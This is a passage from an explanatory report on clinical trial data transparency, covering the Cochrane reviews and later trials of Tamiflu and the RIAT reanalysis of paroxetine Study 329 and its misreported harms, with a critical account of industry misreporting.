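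BMJ turned the dispute into a campaign in October 2012, when its editor, Fiona Godlee, published an open letter to Roche. The journal also put the correspondence with Roche, CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) on a public website, where readers could compare Roche's explanations with one another and with its promise of December 2009. In January 2013 BMJ, Cochrane, the charity Sense about Science and others launched AllTrials, a wider campaign to have every trial registered and its methods and results published. GSK signed up to AllTrials the next month and also decided to release 30 study reports on Relenza.

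Roche changed its position on 2 April 2013. Cohen (2013), in *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*, reported that the company had offered to give Cochrane, in stages over several months, the study reports on all 74 trials it had sponsored. Roche would first edit each report to protect patients' confidentiality and its own legitimate commercial interests. It called this a large undertaking, because the report of a late-stage trial typically has 2,000 to 3,000 pages. The reviewers welcomed the offer cautiously, since Roche had promised them access before.

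The campaign's effect is hard to judge, because EMA was opening its archive and a competitor had already agreed to share its reports. But Roche had resisted three years of private requests. The team eventually obtained 107 study reports from Roche, GSK and EMA, and put them online with its new review in April 2014 so that anyone could check its work.

### What the 2014 review found

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, first listed every trial they could find by searching registries, databases and regulators' archives and by writing to the manufacturers. They searched the journals only to check whether anyone other than the manufacturers had run a relevant trial. They then read the study reports in two stages, together with comments by the American, European and Japanese regulators.

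In the first stage, the reviewers judged whether each trial had a suitable design, and 53 trials passed. In the second, they formally analysed 46 trials: 20 of oseltamivir (9,623 participants) and 26 of zanamivir (14,628 participants). They used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not a laboratory had confirmed influenza. This preserves the balance that randomisation creates.

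The table gives the main results for oseltamivir. Except for the duration of symptoms, the differences are in percentage points, so one point means one person in every hundred. The confidence interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Participants | Oseltamivir compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | Adults with flu symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 8.4 to 25.1 hours |
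| Time until symptoms first eased | Otherwise healthy children with flu symptoms | 29 hours shorter | 12 to 47 hours |
| Hospital admission | Adults with flu symptoms | No significant difference (0.15 points) | Up to 0.8 or 0.9 points either way |
| Pneumonia, unverified | Adults with flu symptoms | 1.00 point lower | 0.22 to 1.49 |
| Nausea | Adults with flu symptoms | 3.66 points higher | 0.90 to 7.39 |
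| Vomiting | Adults with flu symptoms | 4.56 points higher | 2.39 to 7.58 |
| Vomiting | Children with flu symptoms | 5.34 points higher | 1.75 to 10.29 |
| Psychiatric events | People taking it for prevention | 1.06 points higher | 0.07 to 2.76 |
| Influenza with symptoms | Individuals taking it for prevention | 3.05 points lower | 1.83 to 3.88 |
| Influenza with symptoms | Households taking it for prevention | 13.6 points lower | 9.52 to 15.47 |

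In adults with flu, Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief from 7 days to 6.3, and it made one extra person vomit for every 22 treated. It did prevent symptomatic influenza, most clearly in households.

The most disputed result was that treating 100 adults appeared to prevent one case of pneumonia. In these trials, "pneumonia" mostly meant that a patient had reported it and an investigator had written it down. No trial had defined it, and none of the oseltamivir treatment trials reported a result for pneumonia confirmed by X-ray. Five trials used a more detailed diagnostic form, and in those the reduction was not statistically significant. Jefferson and his co-authors concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications.

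That is weaker than finding that the drug has no effect, but the distinction soon got lost. In *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, a chronology of the dispute, even Heneghan, who co-wrote the review, summarises the finding as showing that the drugs do not reduce pneumonia or hospitalisations.

The evidence on psychiatric events is also weaker than a single line in a table suggests. The reviewers found the increase in the prevention trials, when they combined the periods on and off the drug. One extra person had such an event for every 94 who took it, but the confidence interval ran from one in 36 to one in 1,538. In two of the main treatment trials, psychiatric events rose with the dose when the reviewers compared the standard dose with double the dose. The reviewers tested so many outcomes that some would be statistically significant by chance. The same caution applies to a result in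 the drug's favour, a reduction of 0.68 percentage points in cardiac events.

The study reports also lowered the reviewers' opinion of the trials. In 11 oseltamivir studies the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some participants or staff might have guessed who was taking the drug. Some placebos may have contained active substances. In a separate comparison that Heneghan lists, the team rated the risk of bias higher as the documents about a trial became more detailed.

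### A second analysis, from patient-level data

Roche issued a press release on 10 April 2014 that called Cochrane's analysis flawed, and followed it in October with a 69-page response. A more substantial challenge came early the next year, when Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) pooled patient-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 adults in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. All nine trials compared placebo with the standard dose of 75 milligrams twice a day.

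Their main analysis included only patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. The median time until all symptoms eased fell from 122.7 hours on placebo to 97.5 hours on oseltamivir, a difference of about 25 hours. Chest complications that led to antibiotics, counted from 48 hours after randomisation, fell from 8.7% to 4.9%. Hospital admissions for any cause fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. Nausea and vomiting rose by 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points, respectively, and the analysts saw no effect on psychiatric or neurological disorders.

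Roche funded the work with an unrestricted grant through a foundation called the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science. It also supplied the data and answered questions about them. According to the acknowledgements, reproduced by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM, 2015), neither Roche nor the foundation had any part in the analysis, the interpretation or the decision to publish. An editorial in the same journal called the research group independent, but several of the Cochrane authors and a British family doctor disputed this.

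Funding is worth examining because a 2014 study in Heneghan's chronology found that reviewers with financial conflicts of interest may be more likely to write favourably about these drugs. But the two analyses got nearly the same results where they measured the same thing. When Dobson's group included all patients, infected or not, symptoms ended 17.8 hours sooner, compared with 16.8 hours in Cochrane's analysis. The figures for nausea and vomiting also agree to within a fifth of a percentage point. If Roche's money influenced the conclusions, it would have done so through the choice of patients and outcomes.

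### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of patients. If oseltamivir works only by stopping the virus, it can't help someone whose fever has another cause, and including such people dilutes the effect. If 70% of the patients had influenza, Dobson's reduction in hospital admissions would shrink from 1.1 percentage points among the infected to about 0.8 among all patients, which is just within the range Cochrane could not rule out. Cochrane's estimate was only 0.15 points, so dilution cannot explain the whole gap. Chance might explain the rest, because there were fewer than two admissions per hundred patients.

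Cochrane objected to counting only infected patients because of how the trials identified them. Laboratories confirmed infection by growing the virus from a swab or by finding a fourfold rise in antibodies some weeks later. Jefferson and his co-authors found that the share of people with such a rise was about five percentage points lower on oseltamivir than on placebo. If the drug dampens the antibody response, some infected people who took it would count as uninfected. The "infected" groups would then not be the product of randomisation alone, and could differ in ways unrelated to how well the drug works.

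Misclassification is very unlikely to explain the entire difference in chest complications. Suppose each group had 1,000 patients, and 700 in the placebo group counted as infected. At 8.7%, about 61 of them had a chest complication. If the antibody effect removed 50 people from the oseltamivir group's count, 650 would remain, and at 4.9% about 32 of them had a complication. To account for the difference of 29, almost 60% of the 50 people removed would have needed antibiotics for a chest complication. The result for hospital admissions is less secure because the numbers are smaller, and eight of the 50 would be enough to explain the difference. Someone with the patient-level data could avoid the problem by selecting only patients whose swab was positive before their first dose.

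Cochrane and Dobson's group also used different outcomes. Cochrane looked at pneumonia and bronchitis separately and found no significant effect of oseltamivir on bronchitis. Dobson's group combined chest complications and required an antibiotic prescription, which gave them more events and excluded trivial ones. But a prescription does not confirm a diagnosis. If oseltamivir eases coughs and fevers, doctors may prescribe fewer antibiotics even if the number of bacterial infections stays the same. In a properly blinded trial, careless diagnosis would affect both trial arms alike and tend to hide a real benefit, which favours Dobson's reading, but the mismatched placebos make it less certain that the blinding held.

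The two analyses hardly conflict on psychiatric events. Cochrane found its signals in people who took the drug for prevention and in patients on a double dose, and Dobson's analysis included neither group.

The dispute rests on a disagreement about how oseltamivir works. Roche and the researchers it sponsored maintain that the drug acts specifically on the influenza virus. The Cochrane team suspects a general effect on symptoms, closer to that of paracetamol. In the zanamivir trials, the team found no sign that infected adults benefited more than uninfected ones. A publicly funded trial in European primary care later gave some support to the team's view. Among 3,266 patients with flu-like illness, those who took oseltamivir recovered about a day sooner, whether or not they tested positive for influenza. But these patients knew they were taking the drug, so their expectations may have affected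 when they reported feeling better.

Which analysis is more useful to a doctor depends partly on whether patients can be tested for influenza. The NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, a commentary on Dobson's results, warns that the balance of benefit and harm worsens as more uninfected people take the drug, because they get the nausea without the benefit. An unusually high proportion of the trial patients had influenza. In a clinic without rapid tests, Cochrane's figures for all patients are the better guide to what a prescription will achieve.

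Neither team could correct the pneumonia records, because the trials had not defined pneumonia and patient-level data contain only what the investigators recorded at the time.

### The official response

Health agencies mostly kept their advice on oseltamivir. CDC reaffirmed its recommendation on the day the Cochrane review appeared. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judged in October 2014 that the results were unlikely to change its guidance, and England's chief medical officer told a parliamentary committee that she would stockpile the drug again. WHO, however, moved oseltamivir from the core to the complementary part of its list of essential medicines in 2017. That year, an expert panel for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control found clear evidence for using the drug and endorsed current practice.

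Officials defended the stockpiles largely with studies of patients hospitalized during the 2009 pandemic, in which those who received the drug died less often. Roche's trials had mostly enrolled otherwise healthy people with mild illness, and supporters of the drug argued in *The Lancet* that such trials could not show whether it prevented deaths among the severely ill. They were right that this limited what the Cochrane review could show. But the hospital studies were observational, meaning that doctors chose who got the drug rather than assigning it at random.

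Mark Jones, one of the Cochrane authors, identified a flaw in such studies known as immortal time bias. A patient who dies on the first day in hospital may never receive the drug and so counts as untreated, while one who starts it on the third day must have survived until then. A useless drug can therefore appear to save lives unless the analysis accounts for when each patient started treatment. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a review of both camps' arguments, still considered the observational evidence consistent enough to recommend treating hospital patients with confirmed influenza. It also acknowledged that nobody had explained why a drug with a modest effect on healthy people should have a large one on deaths.

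### Trials in hospital patients

No study report could settle that question, because Roche had not run the trials needed to answer it. WHO's September 2024 guideline recommends oseltamivir only conditionally for severe influenza, within 48 hours of the first symptoms. For patients with milder illness who are at high risk of getting worse, it conditionally recommends a newer drug, baloxavir. The *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2026) describes the evidence behind the guideline's advice on antivirals and add-on treatments as being of low or very low certainty. The systematic review for the guideline had trial data on just 74 patients for whether oseltamivir prevents deaths in severe influenza, according to a March letter by Sandercock (2026), who chairs the data monitoring committee of RECOVERY, a large British-led trial in hospital patients.

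The first randomised results from intensive care came in 2026. REMAP-CAP, an international trial that tests several treatments at once, assigned 442 critically ill patients with confirmed influenza to five days of oseltamivir, ten days of it, or no antiviral. The investigators stopped the comparison early, when the results crossed a preset threshold for harm. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu "Pre-Release"* (2026) reports that 19.8% of patients on five days of the drug died within 90 days, compared with 19.4% on ten days and 13.7% without it.

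After adjusting for differences between the patients, the investigators found that the odds of death were about twice as high on oseltamivir, and they calculated a 98% probability that the drug was harmful. They saw the results in March, shortly before the Australian influenza season, and warned the health authorities before publishing. Burrell, Webb and Cheng report in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that Australian intensive care units were then advised to pause the drug for critically ill patients. They stress that the result does not apply to people who take the drug at home, patients on ordinary wards or children under 12.

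The size of the harm is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the five-day course ran from almost no increase in the odds of death to more than a fourfold one. The SGEM (2026), a podcast on the evidence in emergency medicine, points out several weaknesses:

- Only 79 of the 139 hospitals were willing to leave patients untreated, so the untreated group came from a narrower set of hospitals.
- More of the patients on oseltamivir were already on ventilators or drugs to support their blood pressure. The raw difference in deaths was about 5.8 percentage points, and statistical adjustment raised it to 9.7.
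- Doctors knew who was taking the drug, and the investigators did not record what other medicines patients received afterwards.
- Of all the participants, 42% had taken one dose of oseltamivir before the trial assigned them to a group.
- The investigators wrote the analysis plan for this comparison after the stopping threshold had been reached, though they posted it before the final analysis.

Even so, the podcast's reviewers advise against routine use in such patients. ContagionLive also judged the imbalance between the groups too small to dismiss the result, and noted that harm looked more likely in patients who had been ill for at least five days. Timing might explain that pattern, since an antiviral can do less once the virus has largely stopped multiplying, but the subgroups are too small to establish it.

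RECOVERY is still assigning hospital patients, including the critically ill, to oseltamivir or usual care. By March its comparison had included 451 patients. Sandercock (2026) wrote in June, in *RECOVERY trial DMC report*, that the trial's monitoring committee had reviewed REMAP-CAP's data alongside its own and "saw no cogent reason" to change the trial. RECOVERY's organisers say a serious, previously unnoticed harm is possible but would be very surprising after decades of use.

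For patients on ordinary wards, the available studies are still observational, and they tend to favour the drug. CHEST Physician describes one in which 1.2% of treated patients moved to intensive care, compared with 2.0% of the others, though the researchers warned that the groups may have differed in other ways. CIDRAP's *Oseltamivir cuts risk of flu-related ICU admission, shortens hospital stays in kids* describes a study of hospitalised children that linked treatment to a 31% lower risk of needing intensive care. In September 2026, CDC still recommended oseltamivir for patients hospitalised with influenza, and neither its guidance nor WHO's yet reflected REMAP-CAP's results, as ContagionLive noted.

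## The reanalysis of paroxetine Study 329

In 2015 outside researchers reanalysed Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil in the United States, Seroxat in Britain) in adolescents. They used the trial's study report, as the Cochrane team had done for the Tamiflu trials, but also its patient-level data and about a third of its completed case report forms. A 2001 journal article had reported that the drug worked and was well tolerated. The reanalysis concluded that it was neither effective nor safe in this trial.

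### The trial and the 2001 article

SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GSK in 2000, ran the trial at 12 academic psychiatry centres in the United States and Canada. Between April 1994 and March 1997 the centres enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 who had had major depression for at least eight weeks. Of these, 93 were randomly assigned to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo. All of them took similar-looking capsules for eight weeks and had a 45-minute session of supportive psychotherapy each week. Those who improved could stay on their treatment for another six months. The trial excluded anyone with a definite suicide plan or a suicide attempt during the current episode, so its patients began at lower risk of suicidal behaviour than many depressed adolescents.

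The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the fall in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale (HAM-D), where a higher score means worse depression. The other was the share of "responders", patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The planners decided that a 4-point difference between drug and placebo would be large enough to matter to patients, and calculated that they needed 100 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruitment was slow. The researchers checked the scores of 189 patients without breaking the blind, found less variation than expected, and reduced the target to 275 patients in total. This was reasonable, because with less variation about 63 patients per group would have been enough.

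Martin Keller, then chief of psychiatry at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* (JAACAP). They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents".

An FDA officer who reviewed the trial the next year disagreed, writing that it "should be considered as a failed trial" because neither drug had done significantly better than placebo (Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). That year, according to the New York attorney general's office, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. All were off-label, meaning that FDA had not approved the drug for that use. GSK's marketing campaign had described Study 329 as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".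 Nobody can say how many of those doctors prescribed the drug because of the article, but most heard only the sales force's account of the trial, which was the opposite of the FDA reviewer's.

### What the lawsuits released

The FDA did not release study reports, so many documents on Study 329 became public through hearings and lawsuits. In February 2004, an internal company document surfaced at an FDA hearing on antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in minors. It acknowledged that neither Study 329 nor a second trial had shown paroxetine to work in this age group, and proposed publishing the favourable parts of Study 329.

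Later that year Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK for consumer fraud. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, an essay on trial reporting, the suit alleged that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data, creating a false impression that paroxetine was safe and effective for depressed children. GSK settled within months and agreed to post trial results online. When the reanalysts began work, the full study report of Study 329 and most of its appendices were already on the company's public website.

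*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, draws on documents released in a private lawsuit over the marketing of paroxetine for adolescents. According to this account, a writer at Scientific Therapeutics Information, a medical communications company, wrote every draft of the 2001 article from a summary of the study report, and the named authors had limited input. Her name appeared in small print, with thanks for "editorial assistance". The 2001 article was later enclosed with letters to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine off-label. Its named authors have denied that it was ghostwritten.

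The largest case ended in 2012, when GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, only some of which concerned paroxetine. The charges included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). They also included an allegation that GSK "participated in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article".

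Litigation can expose drafts, letters and marketing plans that a regulator's file would not normally contain. These records can show why a company reported a trial as it did, while a study report shows only what the trial measured. But outsiders get them only if somebody sues and a judge or a settlement makes them public. Lawyers also select documents to win a case, so the released set may omit documents that help neither side.

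### The RIAT procedure

By 2013 several researchers had large collections of such papers and no accepted way to publish a trial that they had not run. Doshi, Dickersin and colleagues, in *Restoring invisible and abandoned trials*, proposed one in June of that year. They held about 178,000 pages of company documents, from lawsuits over drugs such as paroxetine and gabapentin and from requests to EMA. The initiative took its name, RIAT, from the article's title. It works as follows:

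1. Outsiders obtain the study report and any other data, and collect evidence that the trial is "abandoned". A trial is abandoned if it remains unpublished and its sponsor is not working to publish it, or if other researchers have documented misreporting and the authors have not corrected it.
2. The outsiders announce publicly what they hold and send a copy to the sponsor and, for a published trial, to its authors. In the first round, the organisers asked sponsors to state their intentions within 30 days.
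3. The sponsor has a year to publish or correct the trial. After that, anyone may publish from the available data.
4. The outsiders offer a journal the evidence of abandonment and ask whether it is interested.
5. They analyse the trial as the protocol and its formal amendments specify. Any other analysis is discouraged, and they must label it as exploratory.
6. They publish the article together with the underlying data and an audit record, which gives the page and paragraph of the study report behind each part of the article.

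The audit record is a response to the objection that the new authors could be as selective as the old ones. Condensing a study report into an article can shrink it more than a thousandfold, and whoever does this must decide what to leave out. With the record, a critic can find the passage behind each statement and see what lies next to it, though the record cannot make those decisions fair. Doshi and colleagues also expected a complaint about intellectual property. They replied that nobody can steal documents that a judge or regulator has already released unconditionally, and that RIAT authors would claim credit for the reporting and not for the trial.

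RIAT's organisers wrote to GSK on 14 June 2013, but the company gave no sign that it would correct any of its trials. It later wrote that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and that it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading". A team led by Jon Jureidini, a psychiatrist at the University of Adelaide, then reanalysed the trial and published the result in the BMJ as *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015).

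An earlier RIAT article had covered a cancer surgery trial that was only partly published. As far as the team knew, Study 329 was the first misreported trial that outsiders reanalysed under the scheme. Researchers have since applied RIAT to STAR*D, a publicly funded American trial that no drug company ran. It is the most influential study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails. *Restoring STAR*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the part of the trial in which patients added a second drug to the first, because STAR*D's main articles had departed from the protocol's analysis plan. Earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than those articles gave, with only 3.1% to 8.4% of patients in sustained remission after 12 months.

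### Seventy-seven thousand pages, one at a time

Roche had asked the Cochrane reviewers for an analysis plan and then declined to give them more data. GSK behaved better with Jureidini's team, which submitted its plan on 28 October 2013. GSK approved the plan on 4 December and gave the team the patient-level datasets through a secure website. After some months of negotiation, it added the case report forms of all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages with identifying details removed.

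The reanalysts could read the forms only one page at a time, through a remote desktop they called "the periscope". They could not print pages, write notes on them, sort them or prepare sets for several people to code independently, so one person did the reading and a second helped with unclear cases. Reading a third of the forms took about a thousand hours.

The team therefore chose the 85 patients listed in the study report as having withdrawn and eight others who, according to the report, had become suicidal. Of these 93 patients, 31 had taken paroxetine, 40 imipramine and 22 placebo. At least 1,000 pages were missing from their forms. One form contained a sheet marking pages 114 to 223 as missing, with no reason given.

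For these 93 patients, the forms recorded 493 adverse events, while the listings in the study report had 443. The listings missed 14% of the events on paroxetine, 7% on imipramine and 13% on placebo. Because the rates for paroxetine and placebo are close, careless copying seems a more likely cause than deliberate removal. However, 12 of the 23 missing paroxetine events were psychiatric, compared with 4 of 10 on placebo. The team picked patients who were likely to have had problems, so these rates may not apply to the 182 whose forms it didn't check.

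The reanalysts also used the forms to revise the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The study report had attributed six withdrawals from the paroxetine group to "intercurrent illness", which the reanalysts replaced with the specific event in each case. They attributed five paroxetine withdrawals to suicidality. The study report had listed none under that heading, although it did list one overdose. Investigators had also wrongly recorded "lack of efficacy" for six placebo patients who stopped at week eight, even though their depression scores showed that they had responded.

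### The original outcomes and the added ones

The groups did not differ significantly on the protocol's two primary outcomes. For patients who left early, the results are based on their last available score, the protocol's definitive method.

| Outcome at eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in HAM-D score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points | 0.20 |
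| Responders | 60 of 90 (67%) | 55 of 94 (59%) | 48 of 87 (55%) | 0.27 |

The P value is the probability of differences at least this large if the three treatments were equally good. Patients on placebo improved a great deal, and those on paroxetine improved by only 1.6 points more. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference of roughly −0.7 to 3.9 points. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out the 4-point benefit its planners hoped to detect, and it came close to ruling out a small harm. None of the secondary outcomes in the protocol showed a significant benefit either.

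Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancy between their efficacy results and those in the sponsor's study report. The 2001 article reached its conclusion by emphasising other outcomes. The only significant results were on four measures that appear in no version of the protocol: a final HAM-D score of 8 or below, the HAM-D's single question about depressed mood, the equivalent question on another scale, and a doctor's rating that the patient was much or very much improved. The first measure is half of the original definition of a responder, and the result was not significant under the full definition.

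Such results are easy to find with so many tests. The protocol had eight outcomes, but the study report has results for 28. Comparing each of the two drugs with placebo in two versions of the dataset makes 112 comparisons. If neither drug worked at all, we would expect five or six of these to look significant by chance. The exact probability is hard to calculate because the outcomes overlap. The article made no correction for multiple testing.

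The protocol also required the statisticians to compare all three groups at once, and to compare pairs only if that first test was significant. The study report and the article omitted the first test. The reanalysts acknowledged that not all statisticians consider it necessary, and therefore put the paired comparisons in an appendix. The choice makes no difference for the definitive dataset, where a simple test of response rates on paroxetine and placebo gives a P value of about 0.12. The gap was wider among patients who completed all eight weeks (54 of 67 responded on paroxetine and 43 of 66 on placebo), and the same test gives a P value close to 0.05. That is probably the best argument for paroxetine on a primary outcome, but it excludes everyone who dropped out, and about twice as many patients left because of adverse events on paroxetine as on placebo.

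The reanalysts left the four added outcomes out of their results. They wrote that they could readily show that none of the four "stands up to scrutiny", but that reporting them would weaken the principle that a trial must keep to its protocol. RIAT's rules would have allowed them to report these outcomes as exploratory, and a table with the corrected P values would have let readers judge the claim.

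### Counting suicidal and self-harming events

The three documents give different numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour:

| Source | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 (5.4%) | 3 (3.2%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Study report, eight-week phase | 7 (7.5%) | 3 (3.2%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Reanalysis, eight weeks plus the period after stopping | 11 (11.8%) | 4 (4.2%) | 2 (2.3%) |

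The company coded adverse events with its own dictionary, which it has since abandoned, and recorded most suicidal events as "emotional lability", a phrase that suggests moodiness. The reanalysts recoded the investigators' original words in MedDRA as suicidal ideation, self-harm or attempted suicide. Relabelling does not add patients to the count, but it makes clear what happened to them. Even with the old labels, the study report had two more cases on paroxetine than the article.

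Patients were supposed to reduce their dose gradually over 7 to 17 days when they stopped treatment, and those who left because of an adverse event were followed for 30 days. The sponsor assigned events from this period to the six-month continuation phase, even for patients who never entered it, which kept those events out of the eight-week totals. One patient attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug. The sponsor had classed this person as a dropout from the continuation phase, and the reanalysts moved the case to the 30-day follow-up. Including the later events is sensible because stopping paroxetine can itself cause psychiatric symptoms, but it means that the last row of the table covers a longer period than the other two.

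The reanalysts marked one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible, and named three patients whom another coder might reasonably classify differently. If all three had taken paroxetine and a stricter coder removed them, the count would be eight against two.

GSK had argued that the difference between paroxetine and placebo could be disregarded because it was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on which count is used. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives P values of about 0.21 for the article's five against one, 0.07 for the study report's seven against one, 0.02 for the reanalysts' eleven against two, and 0.10 for the stricter count of eight against two. The reanalysts ran no tests on harms, saying they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests. The protocol had also called for simple description. A trial of this size is unlikely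 to show a significant difference in a rare harm, so a non-significant result could not have shown that the drug was safe.

The evidence from other trials is firmer. GSK's *GPRD Study Report* (2004) refers to the company's trial data on about 1,000 children, which suggested that those on paroxetine were more likely to report suicidal thinking and behaviour than those on placebo. None of the children died by suicide. GSK had therefore acknowledged the risk 11 years before the reanalysis showed how one article had obscured it.

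The article obscured psychiatric events by grouping them with common complaints. Under "nervous system" it reported 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, but 54 and 50 of these, respectively, were headaches or dizziness, which are frequent in any group of patients. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15. The article also omitted any event that affected fewer than 5% of patients, so a problem coded under several different terms could fall below the threshold for each and go unreported.

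The study report was enough for much of the reanalysis. The reanalysts' table lists the study report as the source of their count of suicidal patients, and most of that report was already public. The team used the case report forms to add the untranscribed events and correct the reasons for withdrawal. They concluded that a proper analysis of harms needs the forms. That is true for finding events missing from the listings, but the most widely quoted result did not depend on the forms.

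It was also easy to misquote. The science news site IFLScience carried a statement in which Jureidini compared 11 patients on paroxetine with only one on placebo, but his team's table lists two on placebo, one definite case and one possible.

### Replies and criticisms

The original investigators replied in BMJ that they, not the sponsor, had added the extra outcomes before the trial was unblinded. They said specialists had come to see the Hamilton scale as a poor measure of depression in young people, which would be a legitimate reason to change a trial's outcomes. The study report gives a similar chronology, with an "analysis plan" drawn up about two months before unblinding. But the protocol required a formal amendment for any change, and the sponsor had filed amendments for other matters. The plan is not in the study report. The reanalysts repeatedly asked GSK for it but never obtained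 a document from the time that confirmed the investigators' account.

The article's defenders also pointed to peer review. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), Rasmussen wrote that judging whether data support a conclusion is the job of a journal's reviewers, and that a major journal had accepted the paper. This defence is weak because the trial's reviewers had only a manuscript to judge. JAACAP's editors argued more convincingly that the unfavourable results were in one of the article's tables. The article did report serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, but it added that the investigators considered the events related to the drug in only one of the 11. Le Noury's team distrusted those judgements because some investigators had learned which treatment the patient was taking. One of them, knowing that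 a suicidal patient was on placebo, called the event "definitely related" to the study medication because the placebo had failed to help.

GSK's 2015 response was milder than its 2013 letter. The company noted that it had supplied the data, and said the findings agreed with a long-standing view that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidality in young people. Because labels had carried warnings for more than a decade, GSK did not think the reanalysis affected patients' safety.

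Le Noury and colleagues declared competing interests in their reanalysis. David Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs suing GSK over paroxetine, and had also helped to write the RIAT proposal. A law firm had paid Jureidini for expert analysis of GSK documents in a class action over Study 329, and he had published criticism of the trial as early as 2008. Some of the team were discussing a book about the case. Roche had worried about hostile analysts, and two members of this team had worked against GSK in litigation. The original authors had interests too. The BMJ's press release *Reanalysis of antidepressant trial finds popular drug ineffective and unsafe for adolescents* (2015) mentions a 1999 *Boston Globe* investigation that documented Keller's under-reporting of his financial ties to drug companies.

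Several safeguards limited bias in the reanalysis. GSK had approved the analysis plan in advance, the efficacy analysis followed the protocol, and the coders did not know which treatment a patient had received. The team also put its data tables and programming code online. The team's efficacy figures match GSK's, so bias cannot explain them.

The harms analysis left more room for judgement. The protocol named no coding dictionary, so the team chose MedDRA, the standard one, after the fact. It counted all dizziness as cardiovascular, a grouping it called provisional, which helped to raise the number of cardiovascular events on imipramine from 60 in the study report to 130. The second reader of the case report forms had no MedDRA training, and the team did not calculate how often the two readers agreed. The team also read more forms from paroxetine patients than from placebo patients, which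 gave it more opportunities to find missing events on paroxetine. Total adverse events rose in every group under the new coding. The overall rate on paroxetine rose from 1.2 to 1.4 times the placebo rate, a modest change compared with the one for psychiatric events.

### Warnings before 2015, and the journal's long review

Regulators had acted on the risk long before the reanalysis. Britain's regulator advised doctors in June 2003 not to treat depression in under-18s with paroxetine. Its criminal inquiry into GSK's conduct ended in 2008 without charges. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thinking and behaviour in young people on antidepressants. The agency has never approved paroxetine for anyone under 18.

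That warning covers antidepressants as a class, and doctors still argue about it. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, accept that there are legitimate concerns about children. They argue that the evidence shows no increase in completed suicide among the young and points to a protective effect in adults. Study 329 cannot settle the dispute because it was a short trial of two drugs, and its count covers suicidal thoughts and self-injury, not deaths.

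The journal responded far more slowly than the regulators. Critics formally asked JAACAP to retract the article in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023, according to a complaint by George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who once represented families whose children died by suicide after taking the drug. The journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, refused to intervene, and The BMJ reported that Brown University stayed silent about its faculty's part in the trial. By October 2025, other papers had cited the article 451 times, some approvingly.

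Murgatroyd sued the academy and the journal's publisher, Elsevier, on 8 September 2025 under a District of Columbia consumer protection law, alleging that they were selling a fraudulent article, at $41.50 a copy on the journal's website. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while an investigation continues. It was the first such warning on the article in 24 years. Both Murgatroyd and Jureidini attributed the notice to the lawsuit, and the journal would not explain the timing. Retraction Watch quoted Doshi, who called the notice "devoid of detail" because it did not state what the concerns were, who was conducting the review or when it would finish.

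A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported. The judge held that Murgatroyd lacked standing because a journal article is not a consumer good, meaning something people buy for personal or household use. The judge did not address whether the article was accurate, and Murgatroyd may file again on other grounds.

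Five days before the ruling, Murgatroyd had asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider whether JAACAP belongs in its index of journals. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) cites the publishing industry's ethical guidelines, under which a journal should retract findings if there is clear evidence that they are unreliable. Murgatroyd treats GSK's 2012 settlement as a criminal conviction for misrepresenting the trial. This goes further than Retraction Watch, which describes the charge about the article as an allegation. When the judge ruled, the journal's review was still open and the article was still on sale.

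## EMA Policy 0070 and the publication of redacted study reports

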